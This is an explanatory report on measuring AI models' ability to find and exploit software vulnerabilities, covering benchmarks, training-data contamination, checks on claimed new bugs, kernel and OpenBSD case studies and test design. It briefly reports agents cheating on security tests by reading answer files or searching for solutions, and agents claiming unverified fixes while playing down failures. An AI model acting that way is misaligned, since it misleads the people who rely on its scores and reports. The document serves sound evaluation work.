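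Planting bugs reduces the risk of recall but doesn't remove it, because a model may still know the original program or the old bug behind a planted one. The protection is also temporary. *HonestCyberEval* (2024) built a test from the competition's semi-final version of the web server Nginx, which had 14 planted bugs, and called it highly unlikely that the tested models had trained on such recent material. But the organisers had already published the bugs and their solutions, so the training data of a 2026 model may well include them.

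Results on planted bugs are usually good evidence that a model can work without a public record of the bug, but poor evidence of how many natural bugs it would find. They are most useful for comparing two models on the same flaws, though even then one model might just be better at spotting artificial mistakes.

Another kind of test uses real systems with no planted bugs. FrontierCyber, an evaluation by the AI testing company Irregular, sets a goal such as breaking a particular protection. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones. Some challenges require a new vulnerability and others can be solved with a known one, so these percentages don't measure how often the model found new vulnerabilities.

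### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

A trigger shows that an input can reach a bug, but not what an attacker could gain from it. A message that crashes the lamp controller supports the CVSS score of 7.5. Supporting the score of 9.8 requires an exploit, an attack that uses the bug to do more than crash the controller, such as running the attacker's own code.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a post for Anthropic, makes this distinction and reports how the company's models did on tests of the second skill. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 repaired flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model receives the vulnerable program and the fix, and software checks how much control the model gains over the program. All the models could trigger the flaws, but in the standard harness only Mythos Preview went on to run arbitrary code,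 which it did for 21 of the 41.

ExploitGym has 898 repaired flaws, and the model receives both a description and a working trigger. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 tasks and Opus 4.6 in 15. On CyberGym the same two models scored 83% and 67%, so a buyer who looked only at scores for triggering flaws would have missed the tenfold difference in exploitation. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, people similarly underestimated Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, partly because scores on many of the benchmarks they used were close to the maximum.

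These scores have also risen quickly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber reached 48.5% on ExploitGym in November 2026, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026), compared with about 17% for Mythos Preview in May. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the public version of ExploitBench, according to the security vendor Penligent, which cites OpenAI's figures.

A perfect score on ExploitBench is not direct evidence that a model can find bugs, because the test gives the model the flaw. A company that wants to repair its software may care about exploitation only to decide which repairs are urgent. But assessing how dangerous a model would be if attackers used it requires testing both bug finding and exploitation.

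Another benchmark in the Anthropic post, SCONE-bench, does combine them. The model has to find a flaw in a smart contract, a program that holds and transfers cryptocurrency, and use it to steal simulated funds. The updated version has 12 cases reported after the knowledge cutoffs of all the tested models. Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12, with eight attempts at each. This is good evidence that the model was not relying on recall, but with only 12 cases, its true success rate could plausibly be as low as about 78%. The test also did not require the model to determine whether a contract had a flaw.

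### How these tests go wrong

Running the program shows whether it crashes, but not why. In CyberGym's first experiments, 759 of the models' inputs also crashed the fixed version of the program. Under the two-version rule, these inputs correctly did not count as reproductions, but some were more valuable than reproductions. Of the 759, 35 still crashed the latest versions, and after removing duplicates, the researchers confirmed nine previously unknown bugs.

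The rule can also accept an input that triggers the wrong bug. If a change repairs two bugs, an input that triggers either one will crash the old version but not the new one. CyberGym tried to prevent this by leaving out changes whose notes described more than one repair.

Capturing a hidden flag doesn't show which flaw a model used either. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags on ExploitGym, but 69 of them didn't come from exploiting the intended flaw. ExploitGym uses another language model to check whether the intended flaw was used, which brings back some of the judgement that running the program was meant to replace.

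Known bugs may also be in the models' training data. Shi and colleagues compared success rates on bugs disclosed before and after each model's training cutoff. Opus 4.5's rate was about the same before (19.4%) and after (18.8%), while GPT-5.2's fell from 21.7% to 13.0%. Neither difference is statistically significant, but GPT-5.2's drop is large enough that memorization may explain some of it.

A model with internet access can look for the answer online. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 22 models on a set of security tasks and found that 37.1% of their passes involved cheating, such as searching for published solutions or reading the answers from the test's own files. The AI Cyber Challenge cut off general internet access during its rounds, according to the winning team's paper, *ATLANTIS* (2025).

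A program's change history can also reveal the answer if it includes the later fix or a note about the planted flaw. The competition's organisers rewrote the history of their Nginx project for this reason. A tester can instead give the model the code without its history, although programmers looking for bugs normally have that history and may find it useful.

The grading also contains errors. CyberGym found 18 cases in which the official fix was incomplete, so a correct triggering input could still crash the "fixed" version and count as a failure. It replaced those versions with later ones. depthfirst reports other faults among the remaining failures, including descriptions that don't match the fix.

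Some bugs don't appear on every run. One planted flaw in the AI Cyber Challenge caused a crash only on the second run of the program. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, but some competing systems tested their inputs only once and threw away valid triggers. Another flaw, a number growing too large for its type, needed a sanitizer other than the usual one, and only one team handled it correctly.

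A model's own account of its results needs to be checked with an independent run. When Shi and colleagues read failed attempts, they found that some agents reported a successful fix without checking it, and others emphasized the steps that had worked and played down the failures. Anyone relying on a trigger-based score should ask for the inputs and run a sample on both versions.

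## Judging reports of previously unknown bugs

A model that triggers a published bug may be recalling it from its training data. This can't happen with a bug that nobody has reported, because no CVE record, fix or blog post about it existed when the developer collected the data. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a main reason for testing Anthropic's model on new bugs instead of old ones, and argues that a model's discovery of an unknown flaw must be genuine.

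A model can't have memorised a bug that was previously unknown, but a new bug can be a copy of an old one. Suppose ExampleHub's programmers took `set_name` from an open-source heating controller, whose maintainers added the missing length check in 2021, and nobody told ExampleHub. The flaw in ExampleHub is still real and unreported, and its maker would want to know about it. But a model that remembers the 2021 fix only has to recognise the copied lines, which is easier than working out from unfamiliar code that nothing limits `len`. A reviewer can look for such copies by searching public fixes for code that resembles the flawed function.

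"Unreported" also usually means "not reported in public", so a maintainer may have had a private report for weeks. A general model is unlikely to have been trained on that report, but a security company could train its own model on unpublished reports written by its staff, and a public search would not reveal this. A buyer can ask the company whether it has done this.

### Five checks on a reported bug

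Claims about new bugs range from a crash that a model says it caused to a fix that a maintainer has shipped. A careful reader can go through these checks in order:

1. The bug reproduces. Someone other than the model runs the trigger on a clean copy of the program, as in the tests with known bugs. For memory errors, a sanitizer makes this close to decisive. When Anthropic sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 had found, all 112 turned out to be real, according to Carlini and colleagues. A person usually has to judge flaws that cause no crash.

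2. An attacker can reach it. Reading the code can mislead a reviewer in either direction. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that resembles the lamp-name bug, except that FreeBSD did check the length and set the limit too high. Carlini and colleagues admit that they might have dismissed it, because systems normally have a defence against this kind of overflow. The defence happened not to cover that piece of code, which they noticed only because the model had built a working attack.

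3. It is new. Besides the CVE records and the project's issue tracker, the finder should search its mailing lists and any fixes that developers have proposed but not yet released. The search should cover the faulty function and the mechanism, since two people rarely describe a bug in the same words. It also helps to run the trigger on the newest development version, where someone may have repaired the flaw without mentioning security.

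4. The maintainer accepts it. A released fix that credits the finder is strong evidence. A CVE number is somewhat weaker, because organisations other than the maintainer can assign one. Silence from a busy maintainer is no evidence either way.

5. The count includes everything. One impressive bug could come from three attempts or from 30,000. A fair account gives the number of runs, the total cost and the number of reports that proved false or duplicate. Real flaws are rare in ordinary code, so false reports can easily swamp the true ones, and maintainers of open-source projects already complain of a flood of worthless AI-written reports.

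### OpenAI's Linux kernel run

In mid-October 2026, OpenAI ran a system of AI agents on the latest version of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most servers and, in modified form, Android phones. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that one run, which cost $1.2 million, validated 948 privilege-escalation flaws and generated patches for them. Such a flaw lets someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. The table combines figures from Markovic's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) and OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026).

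| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Lines of code in the kernel | over 40 million |
| Lines that agents selected for study | 2.8 million (7%) |
| Possible bugs reported | 2,308 |
| Reproduced on isolated test machines | 1,724 |
| Exploits that gave full control | 1,169 |
| Distinct flaws behind those exploits | 948 |

The agents took 12 hours to produce the 2,308 candidates and 30 hours to reproduce about three quarters of them. The other 584 could be false alarms or real flaws that are hard to trigger. Even if all 584 were false, about three in four reports would be real, which is far better than the one in 400 that might be real when a strong model judges single functions by reading them.

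A working exploit doesn't always confirm the bug it was meant to confirm. In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of these took control through an unknown flaw other than the one assigned. OpenAI then tightened the instructions and added an independent check of which flaw each exploit uses. In another case, according to OpenNET, repeated crashes came from QEMU, the software that ran the isolated test machines, not from a kernel bug. An agent worked this out and reported the QEMU flaw as well.

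OpenAI grouped exploits that traced to the same flaw, which reduced the count from 1,169 to 948. If each exploit started from a different reproduced report, at least 221 of the 1,724 reproduced reports were also duplicates. The 948 is therefore a better figure to quote than the 1,724, although that count depends on what the reviewers considered a single flaw.

The claim is weaker on novelty. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* that a third of the flaws were being publicly discussed. That is about 316 of the 948, which leaves about 632. How strongly the 316 support the claim depends on when discussion of each flaw began. If it began before the model's knowledge cutoff, the model may have recalled the flaw. If it began between the cutoff and the run, someone else found the flaw first, but the model still had to find it independently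 unless it could search the web. If it began after the run, the flaw was new when the agents found it.

Different people can find the same bug independently. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, that the security firm Calif found using GPT-5.6 Sol and that the security company Wiz independently discovered and reported. So finding a flaw that others are already discussing may still reflect real ability, though it adds less to what defenders know.

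Even the 632 probably include some bugs that closely resemble older ones. The kernel contains thousands of drivers, many of which do similar jobs in similar ways, and programmers who fix a mistake in one can miss the same mistake in another. Comparing a sample of the 632 with past kernel fixes would show how common this is.

Headlines that credit the model with having "patched" the flaws are premature, because a patch protects nobody until the kernel's maintainers adopt it and users install it. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) reports that the agents wrote a patch for each flaw, and that security researchers review every exploit, patch and severity rating before they report the flaw to the maintainers. OpenAI reports that the maintainers are moving quickly. A buyer needs to know how many of the 948 the maintainers have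 accepted and how many they have turned down. Kernel fixes are public and usually name whoever reported the problem, so outsiders can check how many have been accepted.

The agents tested their exploits on an ordinary desktop version of Linux with its standard protections on, which is a fair test of whether an attacker with an account on such a machine could reach the flaws. Only 21 of the exploits worked in the locked-down set-up that Google uses for kernelCTF, a kernel-hacking competition. If OpenAI tried all 948 there, that is about 2%, so most of the flaws depend on parts of the kernel that a careful administrator can close off. Still, 21 from one run is remarkable, because kernelCTF had only 26 successful exploits of this kind in all of 2026, according to OpenNET.

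The $1,213,430 bill comes to about $1,280 per flaw, or about $1,920 for each of the 632 that were not under public discussion. It covers only the charge for using the model, not the cost of building the system, the earlier runs or the human reviewers. The review could be expensive, because there were 948 exploits and patches to read.

OpenAI also reports that stronger models find more vulnerabilities. In June 2026 the company credited GPT-5.5-Cyber with 24 exploits of the same kind, and the October count was 948. But The Hacker News reports that the October work turned the process into a five-stage system of agents. The increase therefore reflects a newer model, a new harness and probably a much larger budget, and we can't tell from it how much came from the model alone.

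### Claude Mythos Preview's discoveries

Anthropic's searches with Mythos Preview in early 2026 used a much simpler harness. Carlini and colleagues placed a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection, and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, identified possible vulnerabilities and tested them by running the program. They gave each run a different file to focus on so that the runs would not find the same bug hundreds of times, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain a bug. A final run of the model assessed whether each report was real and interesting.

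The best-known result is a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The faulty code dates from 1998 and handles a feature of TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic. It checked the end of a range of received data but not the start. The omission was harmless by itself, but combined with a second mistake and an arithmetic overflow, it let an outsider crash the machine.

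This bug does well on the first four checks. It causes a crash, an attacker can reach it over the network without an account, it apparently went unreported for 27 years, and the maintainers have fixed it. It is also unlikely to be a lightly disguised copy of a known bug, since it needs three separate conditions that none of the mistakes suggests on its own.

The fifth check changes the estimate of what the bug cost. The run that found it cost less than $50, but it was one of about 1,000 runs on OpenBSD that cost just under $20,000 in total, and nobody could have picked the right run in advance. Those runs also produced several dozen other findings, all less serious.

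One success in 1,000 runs also gives a buyer only a rough idea of what the next such bug would cost. The usual 95% interval for a count of one puts the true rate between about one in 180 runs and one in 40,000. At $20 a run, that is between $3,600 and $790,000 per bug of this quality. This calculation treats the runs as interchangeable, although each was on a different file.

Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video, cost about $10,000 and found a flaw that had been exploitable for 16 years. Automated testing tools had executed the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). They missed it because the line misbehaves only when a single video frame is divided into an extremely large number of parts. Carlini and colleagues don't consider this bug critical because it would be hard to turn into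 an attack. FFmpeg's maintainers fixed three other bugs the model found in version 8.1.

These named bugs are a tiny fraction of the thousands of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities that Anthropic said in April 2026 it had found. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities by then. Professional reviewers had checked 198 reports by hand. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly on 89% of these reports and were within one level on 98%.

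The 89% measures agreement about severity, not the share of reports that were real. It is indirect evidence that most were real, since reviewers would be unlikely to agree so often if many reports were false, but it doesn't show how many they rejected. The sample also wasn't random, because Anthropic sends the most severe bugs to reviewers first. Carlini and colleagues say only that there would be over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities "if these results hold consistently" for the unreviewed reports.

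The April figures came from a search that had begun a few weeks earlier. Anthropic promised to report within 90 days, by early July, on the vulnerabilities fixed. For comparing models, the number of fixes accepted by a later date is a much better figure than the "thousands" in the announcement.

### Publishing a hash before the fix

Describing unrepaired flaws would have helped attackers, so Carlini and colleagues instead published hashes of Anthropic's reports on some of them. The hash function they used, SHA-3, turns a document into a short string, here 56 characters long. Changing even one letter of the document produces an entirely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from the string or to write a second document with the same string. Once Anthropic releases a report, anyone can hash it and compare the result with the published string to check that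 the report hasn't changed.

A match proves that Anthropic had that exact report when it published the hash on 7 April 2026. If someone else announced the same flaw in June, the hash would show that Anthropic had known of it earlier, but not that the flaw was real, that nobody had reported it privately before April, or that the model had found it without help.

Hashes are also useful only if the company later publishes the documents behind them. An unscrupulous company could publish 50 hashes and reveal only the ten documents that turned out well. Anthropic committed to replacing each hash with its document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maker. For flaws reported by 7 April, the deadline was no later than 20 August 2026, so readers can now check how many of those deadlines it met.

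### Three models on the same code

*AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a comparison of three models that Echo, a security vendor, published in November 2026. Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, searched the same versions of three widely used open-source projects, with the same harness and validation. They produced 446 findings. After Echo removed repeats, false positives, documented behaviour and flaws that no attacker could reach, 121 potential issues remained.

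The drop from 446 findings to 121 issues includes merged duplicates, so it is not a false positive rate. Of the 121 issues, 100 were found by only one model each, 20 by two models and one by all three. Counting each issue once for every model that found it gives 100 + 2 × 20 + 3 = 143 findings, or about 48 per model. The other 303 findings were false, unreachable, intended behaviour or repeats by the same model.

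The word "potential" also matters, because the models rated 55 of the 121 issues high or critical, and Echo's automated testing with triggers confirmed 31 of those 55 at high severity. The models also sometimes disagreed widely about severity. For one issue, in a package with more than 350 million downloads a month, GLM-5.3 gave a rating of critical, Mythos gave a rating of high, and GPT-5.6 Sol reported no vulnerability because it took the behaviour to be documented. After testing, Echo rated the issue low.

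Mythos had the most validated findings overall, but its search cost $303, compared with $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 for GLM-5.3. GPT-5.6 Sol came first on one of the three projects. GLM-5.3 found valid issues that the other two missed, although it was the worst at judging what an attacker could exploit. Echo concludes that the choice of model affects which flaws a company sees, and that companies also need continuous validation and fixing. As a vendor, Echo has an interest in that conclusion. Outsiders can't yet check the findings because Echo has not named the projects while disclosures are under way.

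### An estimate of what all three missed

If three searches find mostly different bugs, there are probably many left to find. Ecologists use the same idea, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, release them and then make a second catch. If the second catch includes a quarter of the marked fish, it probably includes about a quarter of all the fish.

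For Echo's data, suppose the code contains *N* issues and each model finds any given issue with probability *p*, independently of the other models. The expected numbers of issues found by no model, by exactly one and by exactly two are

*f*₀ = *N*(1 − *p*)³, *f*₁ = 3*Np*(1 − *p*)², *f*₂ = 3*Np*²(1 − *p*)

Squaring *f*₁ and dividing by 3*f*₂ gives *N*(1 − *p*)³, which is *f*₀, the number missed. With 100 single and 20 double finds, that is 100² / 60, or about 167. A standard version of the formula, known as Chao's estimator, gives the same total:

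121 + (2/3) × 100² / (2 × 20) ≈ 288

On these assumptions, each model found about one issue in six. Three independent searches with that success rate would all find the same issue 1/6 × 1/6 × 1/6 of the time, or for about 1.3 of the 288 issues, so Echo's result of one is about what chance would produce. This widely repeated result therefore doesn't show that each model had its own specialty, although the headline of IT Business Net's *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026), that the models agreed on just 1 in 121, makes it sound that way. Three runs of a single model might overlap as little, but Mitchell reports no such repeat runs.

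The 288 is a very rough estimate. Sampling error alone gives it a standard error of about 50, and most of the assumptions behind it are doubtful here. The table shows how much two plausible kinds of error would change the estimate.

| Assumption | Issues found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Echo's counts are right | 121 | 288 |
| 40 of the single finds are not real issues | 81 | 141 |
| 20 of the single finds are really 10 double finds under different descriptions | 111 | 182 |

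Mistaken reports are especially harmful to the estimate because they tend to be single finds, and the formula squares the number of single finds. They tend to be single finds because two models are more likely to report the same real flaw than the same false one.

Other errors make the estimate too low. Some issues are surely easier to find than others, and all three models will tend to find the easy ones. The models also worked in the same harness and learned from much of the same public text, so they may overlook the same things. Both effects increase the overlap between their findings, which lowers the estimate of how many issues remain even if the search was not thorough. If the models specialise in different kinds of issues, their findings will overlap less and the estimate will be too high. The only assumption that clearly holds is that all three searched the same code.

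Because the overlap is low, a good model might miss a particular bug on most runs, so whether a model finds that bug is very weak evidence of its ability. The number of confirmed bugs each model finds over many projects and several runs is a better basis for comparing two models.

### The user, the model and the harness

*I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, November 2026) describes how a journalist with no coding experience used two free AI models to find a flaw in WPIDE, a WordPress add-on with more than 40,000 active installations. Finding, testing and reporting it took six hours. The flaw let an attacker trick a logged-in administrator's browser into making unwanted changes to the site. An outside organisation validated the report within 24 hours, and the flaw received a CVE number.

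Otto's bug passes the first three checks reasonably well, and a third party has confirmed it. The models could not have recalled this particular flaw, but flaws of its type are old and well documented. The models could rely on general knowledge of how WordPress add-ons go wrong, which is a legitimate skill but an easier one than understanding an unfamiliar program.

Google's Gemini Flash 3.8 also made the first decision, which was where to look. It steered Otto towards WordPress add-ons, where over 90% of WordPress vulnerabilities occur, and then towards add-ons that manage files. It told Otto which label to search for in the code and explained the protective token that should accompany each request. Otto picked WPIDE, installed it and, in effect, acted as the harness by carrying out the model's instructions, often without understanding the terms. An expert in that position might have quietly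 corrected the model's mistakes, so a novice's success is better evidence of what the models knew.

Otto's diary is poor evidence of how often a beginner with a free model can find a previously unknown bug. Otto deliberately avoided heavily examined software such as Linux, and wrote about one attempt that succeeded. If a hundred other beginners had spent six hours and found nothing, few would have published a diary about it. A company that wants to know what a free model can do would need their results too.

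In more professional searches, the harness can strongly affect which bugs a model finds. The login-software company Okta ran GPT Cyber and Mythos on hundreds of its code repositories, each through four sequences of steps. Okta's *Hunting Vulnerabilities Using Frontier Models* (2026) reports that different sequences tend to find different types of vulnerability. Okta accepted duplicate findings, more work for its reviewers and possibly more false positives in exchange for wider coverage.

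AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* goes further, arguing that the value lies in choosing targets, validating findings and earning maintainers' trust, while small, cheap models are good enough for much of the detection. AISLE sells security software built on this kind of work, so it has reason to play down the model's importance. But Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) points to an analysis in which a smaller model did equally well with more help from the person prompting it.

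Comparisons of models in roughly the same harness provide evidence on the other side. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about 1,000 open-source projects, with one run for each of roughly 7,000 entry points, and grades the worst crash from each run on a five-level severity scale. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each produced about 250 to 275 crashes at the two mildest levels and one at the third. Mythos Preview produced 595 at the two mildest levels, and on ten fully patched programs it reached the fifth level, complete control over what the program does next. These figures count crashes, some of which may share a cause, but a better harness can't explain the difference between the models.

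Anthropic didn't train Mythos Preview specifically for this work. Carlini and colleagues attribute its skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. A security-trained model therefore has to compete with general models that weren't specially trained on CVE records, and a list of bugs found by a security company's product may owe as much to the company's engineers as to its model. Running the same harness with a cheap general model would help show how much the vendor's model contributed.

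### The rise in disclosed vulnerabilities

Google's threat intelligence group counted 5,045 newly disclosed vulnerabilities in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, according to The Hacker News's account of the group's September 2026 analysis. High-risk vulnerabilities rose faster, from 131 to 350 a month, but were still only about 3% of the total. If all 948 of OpenAI's kernel flaws had become public in August, they would have added nearly 9% to that month's count.

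A doubling of disclosures within seven months is hard to explain without AI. But the totals include every disclosure, regardless of who or what found the bug, and submissions to the CVE Program had already grown several-fold between 2020 and 2025. The totals also don't measure what a particular model can do, so a vendor can't use the trend as evidence for a product that hasn't yet found a bug.

Google also found that vulnerabilities discovered by AI are more likely than others to let an attacker run code remotely (Kovacs, 2026, *Google*). Models may be especially good at finding such flaws, but people also choose where the models look and which bugs to report first. A team that points its agents at network-facing code and reports the most severe bugs first, as Anthropic does, will produce a more alarming list than one that reports everything it finds.

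## Designing a test of whether security training improved bug finding

A list of newly found bugs doesn't show what security training contributed, because the model might have found the same bugs without it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security-trained model found 81 serious, previously unknown bugs in Firefox. To tell how much the training helped, a reader would also need to know how many such bugs the general model without that training, GPT-6 Astra, finds in the same code.

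In a hypothetical case, a team trains a general model further on security text, and its score on the 500-question version of CyberMetric rises from 84% to 90%. The team announces that the model is now better at finding bugs. Thirty extra correct answers are too many to put down to luck, but they are evidence that the model knows more about security. To support its claim, the team needs a second test that measures bug finding.

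### The models and their reference points

The original and the trained model should differ only in the training. The team runs both in the same harness, with the same prompt and tools, no web access and one attempt per target. Each attempt ends after two hours or two million tokens, whichever comes first. A time limit alone could leave the token budgets unequal. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to use more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it comes from.

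Nobody may help a model that gets stuck. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) rate AI systems by how much of the work the systems leave to people, and they rank an agent that needs such help below one that finishes alone. Checking the results afterwards doesn't count as help.

The team also has to choose which original model to compare the trained one with. IBM's paper *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* reports that security training gave an average gain of 15.16% when it started from a raw base model and 5.62% when it started from the finished version of the same model. A team that starts from the raw model for this reason should still compare its result with the finished version, because that is what a buyer would otherwise use. Both models should also run at the same numerical precision, since Evertz and colleagues found that storing a model's parameters in fewer bits can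 noticeably change its precision and detection rate.

Some developers do not compare a security-trained model with the original model it was built from. SuperIntel built its two security-trained models from an open model with 80 billion parameters, but Dahiya and colleagues compared them with six general models from other companies instead of the original. The defence model's low false positive rate may therefore come from the security training, or the original model may already have had it.

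The team also compares the trained model with a conventional fuzzer and a stronger general model. The fuzzer runs for the same two hours on each target. If it finds 25 of 100 bugs and the trained model finds 28, mostly the same ones, the trained model adds little to a free tool. The general model's results show how many of the targets are solvable and whether a buyer would do better to skip the specialised model.

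*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) shows the value of that second reference point. It trained a 4-billion-parameter model to gain full control of a Linux machine from an ordinary account. The model's rate of success within 20 rounds of interaction rose from 40.8% to 79.2% after fine-tuning and to 93.3% after reinforcement learning, in which a program rewarded verified success. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded every time but cost about 83 times as much to run, so a buyer could reasonably choose either model. The task differs from finding unknown bugs, but the test guarded well against memorised answers because the training covered 24 programs that an attacker can abuse and left out `find` and Python, which appear in the benchmark.

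### Choosing the targets

The team uses four kinds of target, because each leaves a gap that another can fill.

| Targets | Number | What they guard against |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs that became public after both cutoffs | 100 | Recall of published bugs |
| Planted bugs in private code | 30 | Recall of the program or of a private report |
| Vulnerable-patched pairs | 200 | A model that merely reports more |
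| Live projects | 50 | Success only where a bug is known to exist |

The first group provides the main result. If the original model's training data ends in December 2025 and the team's security text ends in April 2026, every model is tested only on bugs whose first public trace came after April 2026. Each model receives the source code without its change history or a description of the bug. This is harder than the main task in *CyberGym*, which gives the model a description to start from. A bug counts as found if the model's trigger crashes the flawed version but not the fixed one.

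Comparing the flawed and fixed versions in each pair shows whether the trained model has become better at judging code or only more likely to flag it. If it flags 20 percentage points more of the flawed versions but also 20 points more of the fixed ones, it is no better at telling them apart. *From SFT to RL* (2026) gives a reason to expect this: a model trained only on correct answers gets little practice at telling right answers from wrong ones, particularly when a patch changes very little.

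The team publishes its list of live projects before the search begins, so that it can't later drop the ones where the trained model did badly. Nobody knows how many bugs these projects contain, so the team can't calculate a detection rate. Instead, it counts the bugs that maintainers accept and the reports that turn out to be false. For the same reason, Lbath, Suri and colleagues judge systems on real software by the share of their results that hold up.

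### Deciding whether the difference is luck

On the 100 recent bugs, the original model finds 20 and the trained model finds 28. Both find the same 13.

| | Trained model finds it | Trained model misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Original finds it | 13 | 7 |
| Original misses it | 15 | 65 |

As with two models' quiz scores, only the 22 bugs that one model found and the other missed help to decide which is better. If the training had made no difference, they would fall on either side like coin tosses. McNemar's test asks how often 22 fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as 15 to 7, in either direction:

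2 × [C(22, 15) + C(22, 16) + … + C(22, 22)] / 2²² ≈ 0.13

Here C(22, 15) is the number of ways to choose 15 bugs out of 22. A split at least this uneven would happen about 13% of the time by luck alone, so the team can't rule out luck. It also can't conclude that the training failed, because the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about one percentage point to a gain of about 17.

If the same proportions held on 300 bugs, the split would be 45 to 21, and chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about 0.4% of the time. The plausible gain would then range from about 3 to 13 points. If the true effect is as large as in this example, a test with 100 bugs has roughly a one-in-three chance of giving a result below the usual 5% threshold. A test with 300 has about an 80% chance, so the team should have started with 300.

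It now has to collect a fresh set of 300 bugs. If it kept adding bugs to the first 100 until the figure fell below 5%, each check would be another chance to get a positive result by luck. The new bugs should also come from many projects. Finding 20 bugs in one image library may depend entirely on whether a model can handle a single file format, and the test would wrongly count them as 20 separate pieces of evidence.

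The same arithmetic limits what the live projects can show. *CyberGym* reports a 2025 search of 431 open-source projects that found 25 new bugs, a rate that would yield about three in 50 projects. Current models find many more. But even if the trained model found 12 bugs that the original missed, and the original found 6 that the trained model missed, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in four if training had made no difference.

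### Stating the number of attempts

A model can miss a bug on one attempt and find it on the next. If it has a probability *p* of finding a particular bug on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability of finding it at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and the probability of finding it every time is *p*ᵏ. Two models with the same score on a single attempt can therefore perform very differently over repeated attempts. For example, one might always find the same 20 bugs out of 100, while the other has a one-in-five chance of finding each bug.

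| | One attempt | At least once in five | All five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same 20 bugs | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| One-in-five chance on each bug | 20 | 67 | 0 |

With two attempts, the second model would find 36 bugs on average, more than the trained model's 28 on one attempt. A developer could create an apparent gain of that size by giving the newer model one extra attempt. Real models fall somewhere between these extremes, so a report should state the number of attempts with the score, as in "28 of 100 bugs, one attempt each, two hours and two million tokens per attempt".

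Success at least once in five attempts is a fair measure when a program can pick out the successful attempt, as it can with a trigger, but not when a person has to read five sets of reports to find it.

The length of an attempt can also change a comparison. On ExploitBench, GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber when each had 300 turns, but OpenAI reports that the gap narrowed with 600. Ideally, the team repeats the test with longer attempts.

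### Separating knowledge from tool use and format

Suppose the trained model finds 84 of the 300 new bugs and the model without security training finds 60. The training helped, but the gain could come from better knowledge, better use of tools, or more often answering in the format the harness expects.

To find out how much comes from knowledge, the team puts its security text in a searchable folder, removes anything about the test bugs, and gives the folder to both models. The result might look like this:

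| | Without the folder | With the folder |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60 | 81 |
| Trained model | 84 | 86 |

In that case, the original could have looked up most of what the training supplied, and a customer could get nearly the same benefit from a folder of documents. If the original stayed at 60, missing facts would be a less likely explanation, although the original might also be bad at searching. Another run with a folder of the same size on an unrelated subject would show whether extra text alone affects the score.

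The folder should include written procedures as well as facts. Dahiya and colleagues tested general models on five web applications with 118 known flaws. The models found 4% to 8% of the flaws unaided and 10% to 19% with extra security tools. Agents that followed a written testing procedure for each type of flaw detected over 50% per type. Instructions can evidently make a large difference, although the overall and per-type rates aren't directly comparable.

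Tool use needs its own check. In *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model that went straight into reinforcement learning never called a tool, while a version first trained on examples averaged 16.6 turns per attempt. If the original model has the same problem, it might miss a bug because it never opened the right file. Training that fixes this is useful, but a few examples in the prompt might fix it too. The team therefore shows both models some correct tool calls from ordinary programming work and counts the attempts that end in a malformed command or without an answer.

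A trained model may also have learned the conventions of one harness. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) made small changes to the interfaces of test environments and found that performance fell far more for models trained on records of earlier sessions than for untrained ones, although the trained models kept part of their gain. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset*, gives the same warning about sessions recorded in Alias Robotics' harness. Repeating the test with renamed tools and a different command format would show how much of the 24-bug lead depends on familiarity with the harness.

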